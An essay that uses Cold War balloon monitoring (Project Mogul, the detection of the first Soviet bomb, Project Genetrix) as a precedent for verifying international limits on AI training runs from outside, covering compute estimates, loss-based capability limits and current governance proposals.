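# Cold War balloon monitoring as a precedent for verifying AI training runs from a distance

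## What has to be verified, and what it means to do it without consent

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping to an agreement. States have long verified arms-control treaties, and researchers now ask how states might verify a treaty that limits the training of AI models. Much depends on how much a state could learn by monitoring another country from outside, without its permission. The United States twice tried this kind of monitoring with balloons in the early Cold War.

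Project Mogul, which ran from 1947 to 1949, hung microphones from high-altitude balloons outside Soviet territory to listen for Soviet atomic tests, but never detected one. In January and February 1956, Project Genetrix floated cameras through Soviet and Chinese airspace without either government's permission. Neither programme verified a treaty, since no treaty at the time limited the Soviet weapons that interested American intelligence. They are precedents for collecting and interpreting evidence, but hardly for judging whether someone has broken a promise.

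### Evidence from outside

If one state holds back its AI work while a rival secretly presses on, the first loses ground. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may refuse to limit themselves at all unless they can check on each other. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) want verification to be very likely to detect a violation, and to detect it before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage.

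The monitored state is the one whose activity the verifier is checking, including the activity of companies under its jurisdiction. National technical means, a phrase from treaty language of 1972, are the remote sensors and other technical collection a state uses to check compliance with a treaty without entering the other party's territory. By that definition, Mogul resembles national technical means and Genetrix does not. Wasil and colleagues use the phrase more broadly for AI. Their list includes remote sensing and energy monitoring, but also customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers, whose tips would not count in the treaty sense. They include all of these because a state can use them without the suspect's approval.

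Outside collection depends on signatures, which are physical or documentary traces that let an outsider notice an activity, such as heat from a roof or a record of a purchase. Detection means noticing that something is there or has happened. Identification means showing that it is the limited or forbidden activity and not something else. For example, someone who hears a smoke alarm in a neighbour's flat has detected something, but somebody usually has to enter the flat to identify whether the cause is a fire or burnt toast. The detection was a false alarm if the cause turns out to be toast.

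A consent-based check, such as an inspection or an on-site device, works only if the monitored state allows it. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification for large-scale AI, ranging from security features inside the chips to interviews with staff. National intelligence activity is the only layer they say might be feasible for a state acting alone, and they call its effectiveness unclear. They list satellite images, the modern descendant of balloon photographs, among the "less robust" supplements to the six layers.

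### What a training run is

An AI model of the kind such a treaty would cover is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, together with the software that uses them. A training run is the computation that produces or improves the model. In the first stage, pretraining, the model assigns probabilities to what might come next in a stretch of text, and the software adjusts the parameters so that the true continuation gets a higher probability. It repeats this over trillions of tokens, which are words and fragments of words. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever led to good results. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits this second stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants.

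AI training uses AI chips, processors built to do huge numbers of multiplications at once. They sit in racks in a data centre, and fast cables join them into a cluster so that thousands can work on one model. Baker and colleagues count thousands of chips running for several months as large-scale use.

Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs, such as an answer to a user's question. It uses the same sorts of chip as training, often in the same buildings. Each token needs roughly a third of the arithmetic that it does in training, because the software makes the prediction and skips the correction, but a popular service processes an enormous number of tokens. The line between training and inference is also blurred. Reinforcement learning includes a great deal of inference, since the model has to produce attempts before they can be scored. Caputo (2025) observed in *Governing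 AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that companies had begun to raise capability by letting models reason for longer during use, while the laws that governments were drafting largely assumed that progress came from bigger pretraining runs.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Someone who knows the model can estimate it with a rule of thumb:

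C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters in use for each token and D is the number of tokens. The six is made up of about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. Someone who knows the hardware can come at the same figure from the other side:

C ≈ n × s × u × t

In this version n is the number of chips, s their rated speed, u the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and t the running time in seconds. For a model with 350 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, the first formula gives about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The second formula gives the same total for ten thousand chips rated at 10^15 operations a second and working at 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days. For comparison, Wasil and colleagues put the most powerful systems of 2024 at about 10^25 FLOP.

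An outsider cannot see N or D. At most, they could use outside evidence to estimate the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran, and then guess u.

### Four rules a treaty might contain

The obvious rule is a cap on training compute, which would forbid any run above a threshold of, say, 10^27 FLOP. A verifier then has to establish how many operations went into a particular run, including any part of it done at another site or in a later stage. Counting chips can sometimes be enough to rule out a violation. The ten thousand chips in the example above would need more than three years at full rated speed to perform 10^27 operations, so a verifier who was sure of the count could clear that site for the year without knowing what the chips were computing. A site with a hundred times as many chips could pass the threshold in under two weeks at full speed, so the verifier would also need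 to know what those chips were doing.

To verify a pause on large training runs, the verifier must establish that nobody in the monitored state has a run above the stated size under way. Busy chips would not prove a violation, because inference would presumably stay legal. Baker and colleagues divide the problem into two tasks. The verifier must account for the use of every known AI data centre, and must also rule out hidden ones and large scattered collections of chips. The conclusion fails if the verifier misses even one site.

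Under a duty to register clusters, the monitored state would report every data centre above a certain size. Sites on the list are called declared, and sites missing from it that should be there are called undeclared. The verifier has to establish that the list is complete and the stated sizes are true. It does not need to know what the chips compute, because an undeclared cluster breaks the rule simply by existing. That makes this rule the best suited to overhead cameras, though the verifier still has to show that a suspicious building holds AI chips and not ordinary servers. The rule is also the weakest of these as a restraint, since a state could register everything and train whatever it liked.

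A treaty could instead limit capability directly, by forbidding models that score above an agreed limit on some test. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for a text-prediction measure that developers could share. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, with proof of adequate safeguards before anyone passes each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the post does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify a consequence for breaking the rule.

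Log-perplexity, also called loss, measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. At each step the model assigns a probability p to the actual next token, and the log-perplexity is the average of −log p over all the tokens, so a lower score means better prediction. If the logarithm is natural, a score of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, meaning that on average the model is as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" in the region of 0.68 to 0.7.

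None of this is visible from outside. Somebody has to run the model on the text to compute the score, and two training runs that draw the same power for the same number of months can end with different scores if one developer has better methods. A verifier would have to establish that the model under test is the one the company trained, that the test text never got into its training data, and that the scoring was honest. Even full access would leave some problems. Cotra and Denain (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, that OpenAI's published scores cover 13 models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. Nobody else can repeat that test unless OpenAI hands over private code, and a developer that had the code could train on it.

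Scores are also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the score per token. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well, with −log p adding up to 1,000 for each. If one splits the passage into 1,300 tokens, it scores 0.77, and if the other splits it into 1,600, it scores 0.63. The difference in token counts alone puts the second model past Pachocki's window, while the first has not reached it. Defenders of the proposal answered that adjusting for this is easy, and they are probably right, since one can divide by characters instead of tokens. But the adjustment depends on details that only the developer can supply.

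Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. He also gave three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. Loss misses much of what makes models capable because it does not account for reinforcement learning, it is easy to game, and limiting it would push labs to do more of the training it does not measure. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, made similar complaints and preferred caps on compute. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who thinks perplexity is much better than compute alone, because so much recent progress seems to come from getting more out of each operation.

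Both camps have a point. Compute can be detected from outside the building, but it is an uncertain guide to what a model can do. A capability score is closer to what worries governments, but a verifier can't get one without being let in. Faster progress makes this problem worse. By Cotra and Denain's fit, log-perplexity at OpenAI fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A developer would have taken about eleven months to cross Pachocki's window from 0.70 to 0.68 at the old rate but takes about seven weeks at the new one, which leaves little time for the early warning that Wasil and colleagues ask for.

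### Where things stand in December 2026

No treaty limits AI training by any of these four routes. There is only a voluntary American arrangement and a British proposal.

President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out the Accord's four layers. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor assess it, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalized industry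 self-regulation. Deadlines followed in December. The companies are to hire their external auditors by 31 December, and the deadlines for control standards and board reviews are in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

An auditor under the Accord may well see a training run up close, but the auditor's task is to determine whether the company's own controls work. The four layers include no limit on compute or capability against which to check the run, and no register of clusters.

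Britain's proposal is at an earlier stage. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The agreement would take the form of a Manchester Compact, which Britain means to pursue during its 2027 G20 presidency. *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (EconoTimes, 2026) lists human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks among the compact's contents, but not a cap on training. Other governments would receive an incident report only if the company or its state chose to file it, and an independent safety check by nature requires consent.

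In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic concedes that the world cannot currently see what goes on inside AI labs. It publishes figures on how it divides its compute and plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. These evaluators could check far more than any overhead sensor, but they would be there by Anthropic's invitation. A foreign government that doubted the figures would have no treaty right to send its own evaluators.

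## Choosing a signal to look for: Project Mogul and the first Soviet bomb test

In 1945 the United States had no tested way to tell whether another country had exploded an atomic bomb. A bomb test gives off sound, ground tremors and radioactive debris, among other things, but nobody knew which of these an outsider could detect from thousands of miles away. Project Mogul tried to detect the sound, an idea that came from studying how sound travels in the ocean.

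### A layer of air that traps sound

Maurice Ewing, a geophysicist at Columbia University and the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, had spent the war studying how sound travels under water. Sound travels slowest at a depth of about 4,000 feet, and Ewing found that a microphone at that depth could pick up a small bomb exploding at the same depth about 2,300 miles away. In 1945 he wrote to General Carl Spaatz of the Army Air Forces, suggesting that the atmosphere also has a layer where sound travels slowest. Weaver and McAndrew, two Air Force officers who investigated the Roswell affair in 1994, reprint his letter along with many of Project Mogul's other papers.

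The speed of sound in air depends almost entirely on temperature:

c ≈ 20 × √T

Here c is the speed of sound in metres per second and T is the temperature in kelvin. Air gets colder with height at first, because the ground warms it from below. Much higher up it gets warmer again, because ozone absorbs sunlight. The speed of sound therefore falls and then rises. Ewing put it at 1,090 feet per second at the ground, 970 at 45,000 feet and 1,155 at 130,000 feet.

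Sound bends towards air in which it travels more slowly. When a sound wave moves sideways and slightly upwards from the slow layer at 45,000 feet, the top of the wavefront travels faster than the bottom, so it gets ahead and the wave bends back down. Once the wave has sunk below the slow layer, the bottom of the wavefront travels faster and the wave bends up again. It can keep weaving up and down like this over a very long distance.

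The rule for how sharply it bends is the one that governs light in glass:

cos θ ÷ c = constant

In this formula, θ is the angle between the wave's path and the horizontal. Sound that leaves the middle of the layer at an angle θ levels off where the speed of sound reaches 970 ÷ cos θ. At 27 degrees, that speed is about 1,090 feet per second, which is the speed of sound at the ground. So by Ewing's figures, sound that leaves the middle of the layer within about 27 degrees of the horizontal never reaches the ground. This is a little under half of all the sound from a source at that height.

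Trapped sound also fades more slowly. In open air, sound spreads over a growing sphere, and its energy thins out ten-thousandfold between 10 miles and 1,000 miles from the source. In the layer, it spreads only sideways, and its energy thins out a hundredfold over the same distance. Friction removes little more. Ewing calculated that a sound of 50 cycles per second would travel about 4,500 miles at that height before friction weakened it by a factor of 7.5. The loss grows with the square of the frequency, so a sound of 5 cycles per second could go a hundred times as far before friction weakened it as much. He predicted that a microphone in the layer would pick up the explosion of a few pounds of TNT from at least 4,000 miles away.

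A microphone on the ground would do much worse. Ewing noted that people typically hear a large explosion out to about 25 miles and again from about 90 to 125 miles. People in between don't hear it because the sound passes over their heads. A microphone in the layer would have no such silent zone, and Ewing proposed carrying it there by balloon or putting it on a very high mountain.

The weak point in his prediction was the assumption that the explosion would also be in the layer. By the same formula, sound from a bomb on the ground crosses the middle of the layer at 27 degrees or steeper, so it returns to the ground on every bounce and loses some energy there. Nobody knew how much sound from a real atomic explosion would end up in the channel.

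The early evidence was mixed. When the volcano Krakatoa erupted in 1883, barometers recorded the pressure wave going round the world seven times. But Ewing's colleague Albert Crary detected nothing when the United States tested atomic bombs at Bikini in the Pacific in July 1946. He had set up low-frequency microphones at ground level on Ascension Island, almost exactly on the far side of the globe. Charles Moore, an engineer on the project, remembered an enormous push after that to get microphones into the channel itself.

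### Keeping a microphone in the layer

An ordinary weather balloon won't work for this because its rubber stretches as it climbs until it bursts. The Air Force hired New York University to build a balloon that would stay at one height, and *Controlled-Altitude Free Balloons* (Spilhaus, Schneider and Moore, 1948) describes the first results. The team made the balloon of polyethylene, with a fixed maximum volume. Such a balloon rises until the air it displaces weighs the same as the balloon, its gas and its load, then floats at that height. But gas leaks out and the balloon starts to sink, so the team hung a tank of light oil below it, with a valve that released some whenever the balloon dropped too low.

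A capsule of air controlled the valve. A switch sealed the capsule near the intended height, trapping air at that height's pressure. If the balloon later sank, the higher pressure outside squeezed the capsule and opened the valve. When the outside pressure was 5 millibars above the pressure inside, oil ran out at 160 grams a minute, while a good 15-foot balloon lost only about 10 grams of lift an hour.

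On its first flight with a single 15-foot balloon, the team sealed the capsule at 12,000 feet, but the balloon settled at 9,000 because the sun had warmed the trapped air from 9°C to 39°C. This raised the air's pressure from 657 millibars to 657 × 312 ÷ 282 = 727, which matched the outside pressure at about 9,000 feet. The balloon stayed within 150 feet of that height for two hours, until rising air from the desert disturbed it. A cluster of plastic balloons then stayed within 700 feet of 16,800 feet for seven hours, partly by luck, because a faulty valve leaked oil about as fast as the balloons lost lift.

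Neither flight came near the sound channel. A cluster of rubber balloons had reached 51,000 feet and stayed within 100 feet of that height, but only for 38 minutes. Later plastic balloons did much better, keeping their height for up to 60 hours, but the university did not finish developing them until March 1949, when Mogul was almost over.

Even with better balloons, getting the signal back was difficult. The clearest radio link needed a line of sight to the balloon, and the university's engineers did not expect to receive it from more than 250 miles away with the balloon at 40,000 feet, so someone had to keep a receiver within that distance as the balloon drifted. The project was also hard to keep secret. Albert Trakowski, the project officer, later compared it to hiding an elephant in an open farmyard. In July 1947 Roswell Army Air Field announced that it had recovered a "flying disc",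 which was very probably a Mogul balloon train that had come down on a ranch in New Mexico.

### Operation Fitzwilliam

In September 1947 Dwight Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, made the Army Air Forces responsible for detecting atomic explosions anywhere in the world. The United States was about to explode three more bombs, at Eniwetok in the Marshall Islands in April and May 1948. In Operation Fitzwilliam, the services tried to detect those explosions from a distance by every method they could get ready in time.

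The organisers knew when and where each bomb would go off, so if an instrument recorded nothing, they could attribute the failure to the method. They had less control over the methods. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Report of Operation Fitzwilliam Vol 1* (1948), each agency brought equipment it was already developing for its own purposes, and the planners fitted the pieces together as they came in.

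Microphones picked up the explosions at maximum ranges of 1,000 to 1,700 miles. The waves took more than ten seconds from one peak to the next, a frequency far too low for anyone to hear. By Ewing's reasoning, friction hardly affects such waves, so something else must have limited the range. The Air Force concluded that it could not say how reliable the method was until scientists knew much more about sound in the upper air.

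Seismographs did worse. They recorded signals within 500 miles, but those signals had travelled through the sea, and the Air Force judged that existing instruments could not detect an air burst at long range. They might detect an underwater or underground explosion, but nobody could be certain that the signal was not an earthquake.

Radiation counters on the ground or on ships had a range of about 600 miles. Their range was limited by how little debris came down to ground level farther out, not by their sensitivity. Counters on balloons and aircraft could find the radioactive cloud higher up, but any counter could show only that radioactivity had risen above its usual level.

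The remaining method was to collect the debris. B-29 weather planes flew through the cloud with sheets of filter paper in boxes on the outside, and a technician then held each sheet against a Geiger counter. The paper gathered material from a large volume of air, which made this method about a thousand times as sensitive as using a counter to read the air directly. After four hours the technician could usually tell bomb debris from natural radioactivity. The planes collected debris from all three explosions at great distances, and scientists used weather records to work out where the bombs had gone off, with what the U.S. Air Force called surprising accuracy. Most importantly, scientists could study the debris chemically and physically, which the Air Force considered the only source of "unquestioned proof" that an explosion had been atomic.

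Mogul's balloons were part of the same trial. Crary and five colleagues took six tons of equipment to Kwajalein, about 400 miles from Eniwetok, and sent a microphone up to between 50,000 and 60,000 feet. They had advance notice of the explosion, so they could time the launch to have the balloon in place a few minutes before the sound arrived. On 17 May the operation's forward headquarters reported that the results from the balloon were "positive" and those from microphones on the ground "questionable", and that a proper analysis would follow when Crary got home. Weaver and McAndrew reprint that report, which includes no measurement of the signal. The Air Force's summary of the whole operation combines all the acoustic results and gives no separate range for balloons.

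That gives Ewing some support, since the microphone in the channel apparently did better than the ones below it. But it is one preliminary result from 400 miles away, well inside the range of the ground counters, and the listeners knew when to listen.

### Why the Air Force dropped Mogul

By December 1948 officials had serious doubts about the project. Weaver and McAndrew write that the principle proved correct, but that concerns about cost, security and practicality led the Air Force to disband Mogul without ever putting it into use. The Soviet Union would not announce its tests, so balloons would have had to be in the air day and night, all year, each with a receiver within a couple of hundred miles. They would also have been a security risk, because each would eventually have come down somewhere with a secret microphone attached.

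The acoustic method as a whole also struggled to win funding. Northrup and Rock, writing in the CIA's classified journal in 1966, recall that the Air Force's new detection office asked for $30 million for research in the 1949 financial year. A committee led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer reviewed the request and approved only the work on nuclear debris and a study of how to tell explosions from earthquakes. It objected that sound showed little promise at long range and was more ambiguous than radiochemistry, the chemical analysis of radioactive material. Doyle Northrup was one of the detection office's leading officials, so this account comes from the side whose request was cut.

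The committee underestimated how far away tests could be detected. By 1951, better ground instruments were picking up American tests from about 2,800 miles away. The longer range did not reduce the ambiguity, and it weakened the case for balloons because microphones on the ground turned out to be good enough.

Mogul never became a working detection system and never detected a Soviet bomb, though popular accounts often call it a success. It did produce a balloon that could float at a constant height, which scientists went on using for years, and it seems to have detected an American bomb. Seismographs did not make Mogul unnecessary in 1949, although some accounts say they replaced it. They could not detect a distant air burst, and they missed the first Soviet test, which the Air Force found with filter paper.

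### Alert 112

By the summer of 1949, weather planes were carrying filters on regular flights over the northern Pacific. The winds there blow mostly from the west and carried air from the Soviet Union to the planes, so they did not need to enter Soviet airspace. If a filter gave more than 50 counts a minute on a Geiger counter, the detection office declared an alert and treated the reading as a sign of a possible Soviet test.

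It had declared 111 of these by September, and all were false alarms. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the episode for the National Security Archive, attributes them to natural events such as earthquakes. Northrup and Rock also mention volcanoes, ordinary changes in background radioactivity, and contaminated aircraft. Some of the B-29s had flown close to the explosions at Eniwetok and came back radioactive from every flight afterward.

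On 3 September 1949 a B-29 flew from Misawa in Japan to Eielson in Alaska. One of its filters gave 85 counts a minute after three hours at 18,000 feet, and another gave 153. A month earlier, the office had lowered its alert level from 100 to 50. Under the old level, only the second filter would have triggered an alert.

The staff in Washington had good reason to expect another false alarm. A chart from that Friday's intelligence briefing gave 1953 as the most likely year for a Soviet bomb and 1951 as the earliest. But as new readings came in over the weekend, the radioactivity's decay looked more and more like that of fresh fission debris. The office sent out more planes, which made 92 special flights between 3 and 16 September, from Guam to the North Pole and from California to the British Isles. They brought back more than 500 radioactive samples, of which 167 gave over 1,000 counts a minute,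 twenty times the alert level.

The Americans warned Britain that the radioactive air was about to pass north of Scotland, and British planes found it there. Burr points out that Britain's next routine flight was not due until 14 September, so without the warning Britain might have missed important evidence. The US Navy also found debris in rainwater it had been secretly collecting in Alaska and Washington.

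The samples went to Tracerlab, a private company working for the Air Force, and to the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos for an independent check. Chemists can date an explosion from its fission products, the radioactive fragments that atoms leave when they split. A bomb makes all of them at the same moment, and they then decay at different speeds. Barium-140, for example, loses half its atoms in about 12.8 days and zirconium-95 in about 64. After t days the ratio of barium to zirconium is

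R(t) = R(0) × 2^(t/64 − t/12.8)

so after two weeks it has fallen to a little over half of what it was at the start. Chemists know the starting ratio, so they can work back to the date. If several pairs of fragments give the same date, the debris came from a single burst. Fragments from a reactor would not agree so neatly, because a reactor goes on making them for months.

The samples suggested that the explosion took place in the last days of August. They also contained neptunium-239, which forms when ordinary uranium absorbs neutrons, and the Air Force concluded that the device was a plutonium bomb with uranium around its core. Meteorologists traced the winds backwards and placed the explosion somewhere over the Asian land mass. A panel that included Oppenheimer and was led by Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war, reviewed the evidence and agreed that it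 was consistent with an atomic bomb. Later, Los Alamos purified plutonium from rainwater the Navy had collected in Alaska, and its mix of isotopes matched a bomb rather than a reactor accident.

The office nearly lost much of its funding while this was happening. According to Northrup and Rock, a review begun in the spring recommended heavy cuts to the detection programme, and by 16 September the Pentagon's research board had ordered the office to stop spending money on expanding it. The board's chairman reversed the order once he learned what the office had found.

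President Truman announced the discovery on 23 September. Some of his advisers wanted to wait a few days for more chemical analysis, but they learned during their meeting that a rumour was about to reach the newspapers. Truman did not say how the United States knew. According to Burr, the Soviet leadership had been unaware that the United States had any system for detecting nuclear tests, and found out how it worked from spies at the British Embassy.

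When the alert came, analysts searched the records of the Army's ground-based acoustic stations and found no sign of an explosion. They later reexamined the same records in minute detail and found weak signals at two stations. The signals helped them place the test at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, apparently to within 100 miles and ten minutes, and estimate its size at about 20 kilotons. They would hardly have noticed such faint signals in a year of recordings if the chemists had not told them which few days to search.

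### Trying signals out at home

A government that wanted to monitor AI training abroad could begin by monitoring activity in its own country, as the Air Force did. Companies could tell it when a large training run started, how many chips it used and when it stopped. The government could then compare this information with what its instruments had detected from outside the building, and drop the methods that had missed a known run before it had to rely on them in a treaty dispute.

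The trial should also include innocent activity. Fitzwilliam measured how far away each method could detect a bomb, but three bombs in about a month gave much less evidence of how often a method would react to something else. The Air Force learned how often that happened from the 111 alerts. For AI, the equivalent would be to watch the same data centres while they were running finished models for customers or doing work unrelated to AI.

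False alarms did little harm in 1949 because an alert led only to more flights, and nobody accused the Soviet Union until chemists had examined the debris. Had the Air Force relied on microphones or seismographs, it would have had to decide from sound or ground motion alone whether a bomb had gone off. A verifier should first fund a signal that can identify the forbidden activity, even if another is easier to detect. Other signals are still worth recording because they may supply what the first one lacks, as the microphones did with the place and time. In 1948 the planners had treated each method as complete in itself, and the U.S. Air Force acknowledged in its report that they should have treated the methods as parts of one system.

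Debris was an unusually good signal, and a verifier of AI training runs may not find one as good. Even so, it revealed only explosions in the open, and the 1963 test ban left underground tests legal. The wind carried debris out of the Soviet Union but could not carry out pictures of airfields or factories, so the Air Force decided to send its balloons in to get them.

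## Getting a camera over closed territory: Project Genetrix

American planners in the early 1950s knew very little about the interior of the Soviet Union. *The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance* (Pedlow and Welzenbach, 1992), the CIA's own history of its spy planes, describes analysts relying on increasingly outdated captured German photographs and on interviews with prisoners of war returning from Soviet camps. American aircraft took pictures along the borders, but from 1950 Soviet fighters attacked planes that came near, and many important areas were too far inland to reach. A balloon could drift over those areas without risking a pilot.

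Charles Moore, one of the engineers on Mogul, was by then working for General Mills, a breakfast-cereal company that also made balloons. In July 1950 he flew four balloons carrying cameras and took the idea to the Air Force, according to *Reconnaissance Balloons (WS-119L / WS-461L)*. The Air Force wanted a balloon that could carry 500 pounds at 70,000 feet for 16 days. It spent five years on the system. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, published by the State Department, reports over 500 test launches by mid-1954. In March 1955 the Air Force handed the operation to Strategic Air Command, which ran its nuclear bombers.

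The Space Review's *The truth is up there* describes a 1955 forecast that the Air Force would launch 2,500 balloons, 75 per cent would cross the Soviet Union, and crews would recover 1,000 cameras with about 1.4 million photographs. President Eisenhower approved the project on 27 December 1955, and the first balloons went up two weeks later.

### From launch to recovery

Between November and the end of April, the winds over the Soviet Union blow from west to east at all altitudes. Strategic Air Command's *History of 1st Air Division*, which contains the final report on the operation, describes the basic plan. Crews would release balloons in western Europe, which would cross the target area in seven to ten days, and other crews would recover them around the Far East and Alaska.

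The planners first considered launching all the balloons from Scotland. But the weather on the ground there was often too bad, and a balloon would use up about a day of its short flight before it reached anything worth photographing. They settled on five sites, which also spread out the balloons' tracks: Evanton in Scotland, Gardermoen in Norway, Giebelstadt and Oberpfaffenhofen in West Germany, and Adana in Turkey.

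The balloon was made of polyethylene, like Mogul's later ones, and was open at the bottom. As it climbed, its hydrogen expanded until it filled the balloon and the surplus spilled out, which stopped the climb. If the balloon then sank too low, valves released ballast in the form of fine steel dust from two cardboard boxes holding about 600 pounds each. Mogul's engineers had used oil as ballast.

A timer kept the camera off until the balloon had left friendly territory. After that, a light sensor turned the camera on by day and off at night. At two of the five launch sites, evidently the German ones, crews timed launches of the lower-flying type of balloon so that it would cross the border in darkness.

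The camera had two lenses, one facing out to each side. StratoCat's *Purpose of the flight and payload description* (1956) gives their focal length as six inches and their angle to the horizon as 34.5 degrees. From those figures one can work out how large an object would appear on the film:

image size = object size × focal length ÷ distance

The balloons' average altitude was 45,800 feet, so the ground in the middle of the picture was about 25 kilometres from the lens. A factory 300 metres long would be about two millimetres long on the film, which was enough to reveal a large building site. The camera held film for about 500 pictures. On the smaller type of balloon it took one every 6.25 minutes, so the film would last for about 52 hours of daylight, or roughly a week in midwinter. A second, smaller camera recorded the balloon's altitude and direction along with a wide view of the ground.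 Analysts needed this record to work out where each picture was taken, since nobody could follow the balloon as it crossed.

Another timer switched on a radio beacon. The planners set this timer early enough that even a balloon in a fast wind would be transmitting before it reached the recovery area. Stations from Alaska to the Philippines then took bearings on the signal and located the balloon where the bearings crossed. A C-119 cargo plane flew out to the balloon and sent a coded radio signal that released the gondola, which carried the camera. As the gondola came down by parachute, the plane tried to snag the parachute with hooks on a trailing cable and winch the camera aboard. In training, crews had succeeded in 11 of 33 attempts.

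If the plane missed, it or a boat could still retrieve the gondola from the sea, where salt water activated the battery of a second beacon. The engineers never managed to build a beacon that also worked on land. The film reached photo interpreters an average of 75 hours after recovery, so if the crossing took the planned seven to ten days, they would see the pictures about 10 to 13 days after launch.

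Mogul's microphones radioed their signal during flight, so losing the balloon afterwards did not lose the data. Genetrix could not transmit its pictures. If a balloon came down in the Soviet Union, the Americans got no pictures from it, and the Soviet authorities got an American camera with film in it, which was hard to reconcile with the cover story about weather research. Soviet engineers apparently used some of the film too. According to StratoCat's *GENETRIX (Program)*, they needed film that could withstand radiation, and in 1959 they loaded about forty frames from captured gondolas into the probe that first photographed the far side of the Moon.

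### How many cameras came back

Accounts of Genetrix disagree about almost every total. The most detailed breakdown is the one in StratoCat, which closely follows Strategic Air Command's statistics:

| Stage | Balloons | Share of launches |
|---|---|---|
| Launched between 10 January and 6 February 1956 | 516 | 100% |
| Got away without a known failure or a landing in friendly territory | 387 | 75% |
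| Transmitted a signal that a station heard | 144 | 28% |
| Transmitted for long enough to track | 123 | 24% |
| Entered the recovery area | 67 | 13% |
| Released the gondola there | 57 | 11% |
| Yielded a gondola to recovery crews | 44 | 9% |
| Yielded photographs | 40 | 8% |

Pedlow and Welzenbach count 46 recoveries because they include two gondolas found later, the second in 1958. They subtract four whose cameras malfunctioned and eight whose pictures had no intelligence value, which leaves 34 balloons with useful photographs. Subtracting only the four malfunctions from the original 44 gives Strategic Air Command's figure of 40, and subtracting the eight as well gives the 32 reported in The Space Review. So 40, 34 and 32 are probably the same count with different cut-off dates and different standards for a useful photograph.

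*Hexagon (KH-9) Mapping Camera Program and Evolution* (Burnett, 2012) gives another set of figures, with 512 launched, 54 recovered and 31 usable. Burnett wrote this history of a later satellite camera in 1982 and drew heavily on other histories for earlier programmes, so his account of them is further from the original records. His 54 may include some of the gondolas that came down in friendly countries without reaching the target, but that is a guess. *Reconnaissance Balloons (WS-119L / WS-461L)* gives 448 launches and 44 recoveries. Leaving out failed launches would not explain the 448, because by Strategic Air Command's count that would bring the total down to 399.

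The Air Force launched at least ten balloons for each useful set of pictures, whichever of the conflicting figures are used. The CIA's figures give a yield of 34 ÷ 516, or 6.6 per cent, and the other pairs of figures for launches and usable films give between 6 and 10 per cent.

Splitting the yield into steps shows where the balloons went. Using the 32 useful films from the main operation:

387/516 × 67/387 × 44/67 × 32/44 = 0.75 × 0.17 × 0.66 × 0.73 ≈ 0.06

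The four factors are the shares of balloons that launched safely, reached the recovery area, were recovered and had useful film. Crews lost a third of the gondolas that reached the recovery area, partly because the radio release often failed and partly because the tracking stations covered the Bering Sea poorly. The Air Force added a station at Nome, Alaska, but it opened after the operation had ended.

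Most of the losses came during the crossing. The planners had expected 75 per cent of all the balloons they launched to get across. Of the 516 launched, 387 got away safely, which is exactly 75 per cent. The forecast would therefore have held only if all 387 had reached the other side, but about one in six did.

### The Soviet defences catch up

The first nine balloons left on 10 January, eight from Turkey and one from Giebelstadt. Three days later, three of them left Soviet airspace and C-119s caught all three gondolas in the air, according to Joel Carpenter's account in *Giebelstadt, West Germany*, a collection of writings on the launches. For a while, about one in four of the balloons launched reached the recovery area. The Air Force raised the daily limit from 10 launches to 20 on 17 January, 30 on 25 January and 40 on 28 January.

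But hardly any of the later balloons got through. Of the 184 that Strategic Air Command counted as successfully launched on or after 25 January, stations heard only 20 transmit, and crews recovered two. Subtracting these from the totals leaves a little over 200 successful launches before that date, with about 124 heard and 42 recovered. The recovery rate fell from about 20 per cent to about 1 per cent. The later balloons had as much time to cross as the earlier ones, since the last went up on 6 February and Strategic Air Command kept counting until 5 March.

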